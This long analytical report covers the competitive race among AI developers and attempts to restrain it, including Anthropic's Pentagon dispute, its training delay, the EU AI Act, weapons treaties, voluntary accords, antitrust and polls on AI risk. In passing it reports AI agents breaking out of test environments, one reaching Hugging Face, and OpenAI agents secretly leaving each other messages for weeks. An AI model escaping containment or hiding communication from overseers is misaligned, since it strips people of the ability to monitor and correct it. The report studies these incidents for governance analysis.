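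Neither delay lasted once a rival had a similar product. But when Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, no one else had an equivalent ready. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. It also briefed senior officials before the announcement, which came five weeks after Hegseth had declared the company a risk. According to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began using the model.

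Liberal.gr's *Τραμπ*, citing Quartz, reported that Trump then told CNBC that Anthropic could be "very useful" but that OpenAI had already filled its role. The government could do without Anthropic for ordinary chatbot work, but it could not find an equivalent to Mythos elsewhere that month. A developer that holds back its best model has bargaining power only until its competitors catch up.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

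In a September essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had, on its own, postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Other pauses had followed the summer's break-ins, but he said no incident had prompted this delay.

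The company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI, though smaller-scale research continues. The wait limits the company's internal use of a model, which delaying its release would not.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. An example with invented numbers shows how the effect can be so small. Suppose Anthropic has a one in four chance of being the first to reach some dangerous capability, and six weeks without a large training run sets it back by only ten days because its smaller experiments continue. The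 expected delay for the world is then two and a half days, and less if a rival is close behind.

The result agrees with the race models, in which one firm's restraint removes only part of the danger. But the estimate covers only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a flaw that would have let its next model escape, the benefit could be far greater than a three-day delay. The announcement may also make it easier for other developers to do the same, or give them a chance to overtake Anthropic.

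The delay also costs Anthropic less than it sounds, because its computers can keep serving customers and running smaller experiments until January. The delay is therefore a weaker test of the company's sincerity than the refusal in February, when Anthropic did not control how much it would lose.

### The effect on later contracts and on public debate

The most lasting effect of Anthropic's refusal may be to make it harder for the next company to refuse. Hegseth had already ordered officials in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a company that has built limits into its model and will not accept those terms risks exclusion from all Pentagon work, including work it does for other contractors. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic made this argument in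 its request for a rehearing.

Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They warned that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Several had served in Democratic administrations, but their argument does not depend on their politics. Developers might now avoid offering the Pentagon safeguards that they could later want to keep.

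Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary must weigh the "deeply sobering" prospects that both sides had raised: an AI that shuts down in the middle of an operation and an AI that invents targets. That is a reasonable view of who decides for the armed forces, but officials could also have exercised that authority by simply not buying Claude, which Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do.

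The refusal also drew public attention to the contract terms. Before February, few people outside the industry knew that the Pentagon wanted developers to give up their own limits. Afterwards, OpenAI published part of its agreement and changed it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records, although their employers were competing for the same work. Google's staff had forced the company's 2018 decision, and developers still depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find another job.

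Hegseth could do without Anthropic because its competitors were willing to sign. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to force one of the companies to comply. Each of the three could reason that its own refusal would change nothing, but this was true only as long as the others reasoned the same way and signed.

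## Treaties, laws and voluntary pledges

If a law or treaty bound every supplier or every army, the argument that someone else will build the system anyway would no longer hold. Few such rules exist for AI. The strictest in force, the European Union's AI Act, covers products sold in Europe and does not apply to armed forces.

### The EU AI Act

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. These include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents and AI acting outside human control, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

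Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, test a model and order its developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have the model restricted or recalled. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office prefers to begin with talks, and if a company makes promises during them, the Commission can make those promises legally binding.

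A fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about eleven days' revenue. A company that expected a large first-mover advantage might accept that as a cost of releasing early. Losing the European market would cost far more, so the power to recall a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Its recitals, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, also address systems with both civilian and military uses. If a developer sells the same chatbot to hospitals and to an army, the Act covers the chatbot because it has civilian customers, but exempts the army's use of it. A separate version built only for the army, with fewer refusals, would also be exempt. The EU's lawmakers reasoned that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is better suited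 to regulating lethal force.

A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests "in real world conditions". The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act did not apply to them. A Commission official partly disagreed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is being tested, but they do apply once it gets out and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies within weeks. People familiar with the plan said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

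Even if the courts accept the official's reading, the rules would apply only after a model had escaped. They could be used to punish a developer for a hacked server, but by then it would be too late to prevent a lasting loss of control.

Other large jurisdictions have less regulation than Europe. The United States has no comparable federal law, though in June 2026 OpenAI proposed one, and a Republican and a Democrat circulated a draft bill (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt institutions that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Europe's rules also mainly concern what reaches the public.

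### A treaty that excludes defence

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Legal scholars call it the first binding international treaty on AI, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have all signed it. It needs five ratifications to take effect, but by September 2026 only the EU had ratified it. Until the convention takes effect, signatories are only required to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose.

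The convention would not restrain military AI even if it were in force. SecurityWeek quotes its provision that "matters relating to national defense do not fall within the scope". The European Commission (2025) attributes this exclusion to the Council's founding statute. States also need not apply the convention to work that protects their national security, although they must still respect human rights law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes that the national security exemption covers private companies as well as state agencies.

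The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far governments can get credit for signing it without having to change much at home.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Rules for AI weapons would most naturally come under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one country can stop a proposal that every other country supports. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that most often blocked proposals this way.

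At the 2021 review conference, these four prevented the majority from opening negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States instead suggested a voluntary code of conduct, which received little support. China was among 40 countries that had called for new law, but it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, which would have left it free to develop them.

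In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). General Assembly resolutions are not binding, however, and the votes of small states do not restrain the armies buying the weapons.

The next review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Swiss radio and television, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries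 agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts who draft the text will also recommend whether it should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu has a point, because the members had never before agreed to draft an instrument. But the decision does not limit any weapons, and armies in Ukraine can replace a drone design many times before 2028.

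The general laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that whoever activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Without that knowledge, it is hard to judge whether an attack is proportionate.

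These talks are evidence against the simple explanation that states deploy AI because no agreement binds them. Several of the governments that most want autonomous weapons have spent years blocking an agreement, so the lack of a treaty is partly a result of their wish to build the weapons. Some may sincerely doubt that a rival would comply, but the United States also turned down a chance to explore what a verified treaty might look like.

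### From the pause letter to the White House accord

Companies can make voluntary pledges without waiting for states to agree on a treaty or a parliament to pass a law. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, called for every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

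At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its catastrophic risks below set thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, and nobody could penalise it. The commitments did lead companies to publish safety frameworks, and METR counted twelve companies with one by March 2025. However, the Future of Life Institute found that four of the signatories have weakened or dropped promises to pause. This is consistent with developers holding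 back only when their rivals must too, but also with developers never having much wanted to be bound.

Governments have moved towards letting the AI industry regulate itself. The first global AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, focused on safety. The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", an emphasis MeriTalk links to the Trump administration's position.

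On 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it asks for:

- controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
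- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text mentions that laws might follow, and Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign.

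The accord goes further than the EU's law in that its controls apply during training, which is when the models broke out. An outside auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for weeks. But the company hires the auditor, and the accord does not require the company to stop if the auditor objects. In Gan's model, such audits do not slow the race. The four layers also do not restrict which armies may buy a model, or for what purpose.

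### Why competitors may not be free to slow down together

AI developers could avoid losing ground to one another by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly deprive customers of a benefit of competition, much as they would by agreeing to raise prices.

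A good motive does not by itself protect an agreement between competitors from US antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because it feared that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that judgement to Congress. An agreement between rivals can also make products more harmful. In 1969, the US government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

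On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the merged company that includes xAI. They argue that the leaders of the other three companies completed an illegal pact when they publicly agreed with Amodei on the day of his essay, and that this pact makes their subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs do not object to one company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

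The suit looks weak on the public evidence. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have had to offer facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Endorsing an essay, as the four executives did, is not an agreement on a date, a speed or a model. Competitors who jointly ask the government for rules, as the July statement did, generally have legal protection. But the suit may still discourage meetings, because companies that lose a private antitrust case pay three times the damage. A cautious lawyer would keep a chief executive out of any meeting where rivals discussed when to start their next training runs.

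Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

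The two chief executives may both be right, because they have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Competitors have long written joint safety standards, and sharing test methods or warnings about a dangerous flaw is unlikely to get them into legal trouble. Agreeing to limit how fast they improve their models is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. The White House accord calls for signatories to meet regularly about standards, which is the legally safer kind of cooperation, and a voluntary accord could not suspend antitrust law anyway.

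The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already lets officials approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. A law limiting the speed of development would avoid the antitrust problem entirely, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Antitrust therefore helps explain why developers have no private pact, but not why Congress has set no limit.

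### Export controls restrain only the rival

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. The rules are binding, but unlike an arms agreement, they limit what Chinese developers can buy while leaving American developers free to use every chip they can get.

Supporters of export controls hope that a larger American lead will let developers there be more cautious. In Armstrong's race model, a leader with a capability gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If export controls widen the gap to 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. But if the controls also make the two sides more hostile, raising enmity to 0.75, the safety level drops back to 0.4 and the risk returns to 60%.

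A lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and no rule requires American companies to do so. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay when it has a clear lead, but its closest competitors are American, so the export controls do not slow them. Raschka found a three-month gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best closed models. The gap might be even smaller without the controls, but a developer with a three-month lead would lose it by stopping for half a year.

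The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. If China succeeds, the United States will lose influence over Chinese AI and a source of information about it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limits on computing power can also backfire when there are few competitors.

Export controls could ease the race if the United States used them in negotiations, such as by offering more chips to countries that let inspectors check how the chips are used. If it uses them only to stay ahead, they look to China like another hostile step in a security dilemma.

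### What earlier arms agreements had to overcome

States have limited dangerous weapons before, with mixed results. Success depended largely on whether others could see a violation, how useful the weapon was, and whether a treaty could separate it from civilian technology.

| Weapon | Could others see violations? | How useful was it? | Could a treaty separate it from civilian use? | What happened |
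|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995 protocol) | Mostly after use, from eye injuries; no inspections | Not very, since armies had other ways to disable soldiers | Yes, because the ban covers only lasers designed to blind permanently | Armies have not widely adopted them |
| Biological weapons (1972 convention) | Hardly; no inspections | Not very, being slow and hard to aim | Poorly, since vaccine makers use similar equipment | The Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme |
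| Chemical weapons (1993 convention) | Fairly well; inspectors visit stockpiles and factories | Limited against troops with masks, greater against civilians | Partly; some chemicals have few civilian uses, but chlorine has many | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Nuclear weapons (agreements from 1968) | Fairly well; satellites can count missile silos and inspectors can measure uranium | Extremely | Largely, though enrichment plants can serve both purposes | Limits on numbers and spread, but no abolition |

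The biological weapons ban was the least verifiable, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme despite signing the convention. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. When anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the laboratory's role until 1992.

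Washington and Moscow valued their nuclear weapons too much to give them up, but they could agree to limit how many they had because each could count the other's missiles. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify a further obstacle. If a military technology looks like its civilian counterpart and is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, inspectors must look almost everywhere to detect cheating. They may then learn secrets that would help their own country win a war, so a state may refuse inspections even if it does not intend to cheat.

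### Weapons, networks and products

AI in weapons is hard to inspect. A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. A state could keep tamper-resistant records of each attack and show them if accused of a violation, but it would then have to reveal how its weapons work.

Software that guides a drone through jamming to a target chosen by its pilot is so valuable in Ukraine that neither army would give it up, and most proposed bans do not cover it. Weapons that hunt people over a wide area without supervision are less attractive to commanders, who have to know where friendly troops can safely go. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the others. A treaty could name the banned weapons without restricting civilian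 drones, much as the laser protocol names lasers designed to blind. A narrow ban is therefore plausible, although it would depend more on self-interest and fear of disgrace than on inspection.

AI in military networks is a worse candidate for a treaty than any of the four earlier weapons, none of which was at once so useful, so hard to observe and so hard to tell apart from civilian technology. The AI runs on classified computers, helps with almost every task and may have the same parameters as a commercial model. An inspector would have to read an army's secret files to find out whether officers were using a model to choose targets or to order spare parts.

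Human control over nuclear weapons is a more suitable subject for agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding, and neither side can check whether the other complies. But a government that let unreliable software launch its missiles would endanger itself first, so each has a reason to comply even if it suspects the other of cheating.

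Consumer products are the easiest to regulate. A company cannot secretly sell a chatbot to millions of people, and an official can test it by opening an account. The product's great value to its maker matters less when a court can fine the company or shut it out of the market. Regulators can attach rules to the sale, so they don't have to separate civilian from military technology. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to ban systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. All companies that sell in Europe have to pay for those safeguards, so careful companies do not lose customers to less careful competitors.

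Rules on sales do not cover a dangerous model that its developer never sells, and such models may pose the most serious risk. Training a frontier model does leave evidence, because it requires data centres visible to satellites and huge numbers of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, so they can be traced, like enriched uranium. But an inspector who counts them still cannot tell whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

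*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check whether developers follow rules on training large AI models. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could take a sample of chips, compare their snapshots with the record, and repeat parts of the training to see whether the results matched. The scheme requires trustworthy hardware and a register of who owns the chips, and much of it still needed technical work at the time.

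Progress also weakens any such limit. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If the number of chips needed to train a given model fell as fast, a run that takes 13,000 chips today would take 1,000 in a year and fewer than 80 in two. Inspectors can find 13,000 chips much more easily than 80. A treaty could therefore delay the first dangerous models more reliably than it could keep smaller groups from copying them later.

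### Whether rules harm those who obey them

The main argument against binding rules is that law-abiding states would keep them and others would not. A dictatorship may hide a large illegal programme for decades, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, but a free press and independent courts make that very hard in a democracy. If AI decides the next war, a state that honoured a treaty could lose to one that broke it. Inspections may also expose trade secrets, and a limit on AI would delay useful medicines along with dangerous models.

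Countries negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines outside the consensus process, and campaigners have long cited it as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia, China and the United States never joined. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave because they did not want to face a Russian attack without a weapon that Russia could use. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main military powers did not join could lose members in the same way.

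But obeying a ban puts a country at a disadvantage only if the banned weapon would have helped it. The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union cheated. The Pentagon's directive already requires human judgment over the use of force, so a treaty that required roughly the same would add little to the limits on American forces. The objection is strongest against broad limits on AI in command and intelligence, because armies use AI there every day and nobody could verify that they had stopped.

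States have less incentive to cheat on an AI treaty when the danger comes from their own systems, because cheating puts them at risk too. But this restrains only governments that believe the warnings, and other governments cannot be convinced by inspections that the danger is real.

The argument applies less to companies in Europe than it seems to. The AI Act sets the same rules for European developers as for American and Chinese developers that sell there, so a French company does not lose its home market by obeying. It may still fall behind abroad. President Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

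States can also make their promises conditional on one another's. A treaty can be written to take effect only after named rivals ratify it, and to let members leave if someone cheats. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice when its supreme interests are at stake. Three months is little time to build a nuclear bomb from nothing, but in AI it is about as long as the leading models' lead over the best Chinese open-weight model. An AI agreement would need faster warnings and a shorter notice period, or its members would have to keep enough people and computers ready to catch up with a member that cheated.

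## What developers, experts and the public say they believe

A government is more likely to keep a promise to hold back dangerous AI if it believes the danger is real. Many AI researchers, security officials and voters say they believe it is, though their answers vary greatly with the wording of the question. The leaders of the main AI companies also say the danger is real, and defend their decision to keep developing AI.

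### How 272 experts ranked the risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, they read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 finished all three rounds. The team could track the response to only some of its invitations; of the 826 people who were sent those, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

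The experts rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush out unsafe AI to gain an advantage, had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

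The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions, and a 7% chance if they took practical, affordable ones. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The panel may therefore think competition is easier to control than dangerous capabilities, although the study did not ask which precautions would work. Competition was also not among the top five concerns when each expert picked three from the whole list.

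These percentages are less alarming than they sound. A "catastrophe" in the study could be a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, an amount Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

The experts held the developers of general-purpose models and the authorities that govern AI most responsible for dealing with nearly every risk. They judged users and the public the most exposed. This fits the explanation that developers take risks because others suffer much of the harm. Passengers also bear most of the danger in aviation, but strict standards and liability give aircraft manufacturers strong reasons to be careful. Saeri and colleagues find such pressure on AI developers weak or absent.

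### AI researchers and laboratory staff

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15% of those they had contacted. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave much higher figures.

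Wording affects such answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the median in the survey's 2022 edition was also 5% but rose to 10% when the question named loss of control as the cause. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity, so the second figure should have been lower, and respondents evidently had no precise number in mind. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superhuman AI, gave 10% as the typical view.

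Researchers mention extinction much less often when they aren't asked about it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses 3,718 answers to an open question about what worried researchers most. Nearly a quarter mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and only a small share mentioned existential threats. A researcher can, without contradiction, give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

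In a newer, much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40% wanted developers to slow down the most advanced AI. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, which suggests that many accept both the warnings and the promises.

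Nobody seems to have published a survey of AI companies' staff that reports a response rate, so the evidence consists of interviews, petitions and resignations. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The university researchers were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

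In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing the Frontier* says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Information Age, *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*). The signatories wanted the option of slowing down and did not demand an immediate stop. The signature count does not show how many of their colleagues disagreed.

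After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who helps lead the company's alignment research, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Safety researchers like them probably worry more than the average engineer, but their statements make it hard to argue that the warnings are only marketing by company leaders.

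### Security officials and voters

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only one in four saw a 10% or greater chance of a global catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, by 2050. Most therefore seem to think that people could lose control of some AI without a disaster on that scale.

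Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they considered acceptable. Many of them work or used to work for a government that is deploying AI quickly. Their answers suggest that institutions can move faster than their own specialists would like. However, the survey may have attracted worried people, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported it.

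Most Americans also want more caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said this about competing with China. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

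Other pollsters asked about a pause. The firm Public First surveyed six countries for Politico from 13 to 15 September, days after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results. Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI until a regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligence.

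| US poll, September or October 2026 | What respondents chose |
|---|---|
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety 30%, slow down 47% |
| Public First | Pause development 48%, continue 31% |
| Data for Progress | Support the Sanders and Casar bill 68%, oppose it 25% |

Between 30% and 68% of Americans want a halt of some kind, depending on the question. In all the polls, few people want AI development to go faster. In the other five countries, too, more people preferred pausing development to continuing it, and majorities in several were willing to fall behind other countries if it made AI safer, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. But nearly half of Trump's voters in the Public First poll said the United States should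 not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks.

A government that speeds up military AI can't easily claim that the public forced it to. But respondents in these polls give up nothing by asking for caution, and many of them probably use ChatGPT.

### Why company leaders say they carry on

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the leaders know about the danger, since they have talked about it so often. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Amodei has estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and that Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%.

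One defence is that the benefits are enormous. In a 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. If so, people would die during every year of delay from diseases that AI could have helped to cure. A world without advanced AI also faces the risk of pandemics and nuclear war, which AI might help to prevent. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, used this reasoning to accept up to a 2% chance of extinction. He called the highest chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter".

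Häggström objects that such a limit can't apply to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

The benefits are also a better reason to build AI than to hurry. Suppose a year's delay caused 10 million deaths (an invented figure), while extinction would kill 8 billion people. Waiting a year would then save lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. A developer who puts the risk at 10% or more, and expects an extra year of safety work to reduce it even modestly, should want to wait. The argument for speed works only for someone who thinks the risk is tiny or that delay would not reduce it.

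Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be among the leaders. A leading company can test safety methods on the most capable models and show lawmakers which precautions are affordable. If it stopped developing AI, its customers and researchers would move to rivals that might take less care. The large differences between companies' safety test results support this argument because they suggest that it matters who leads.

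But several companies were founded for the same reason. Häggström recounts that the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI then distrusted OpenAI. Each new company may have been more careful than the one its founders distrusted, but each also added a competitor, which raises the danger in most of the race models. The argument holds only if a careful developer does more to make its rivals safer than to speed them up. Its leaders are poorly placed to judge this because they have built their careers on the assumption that it does.

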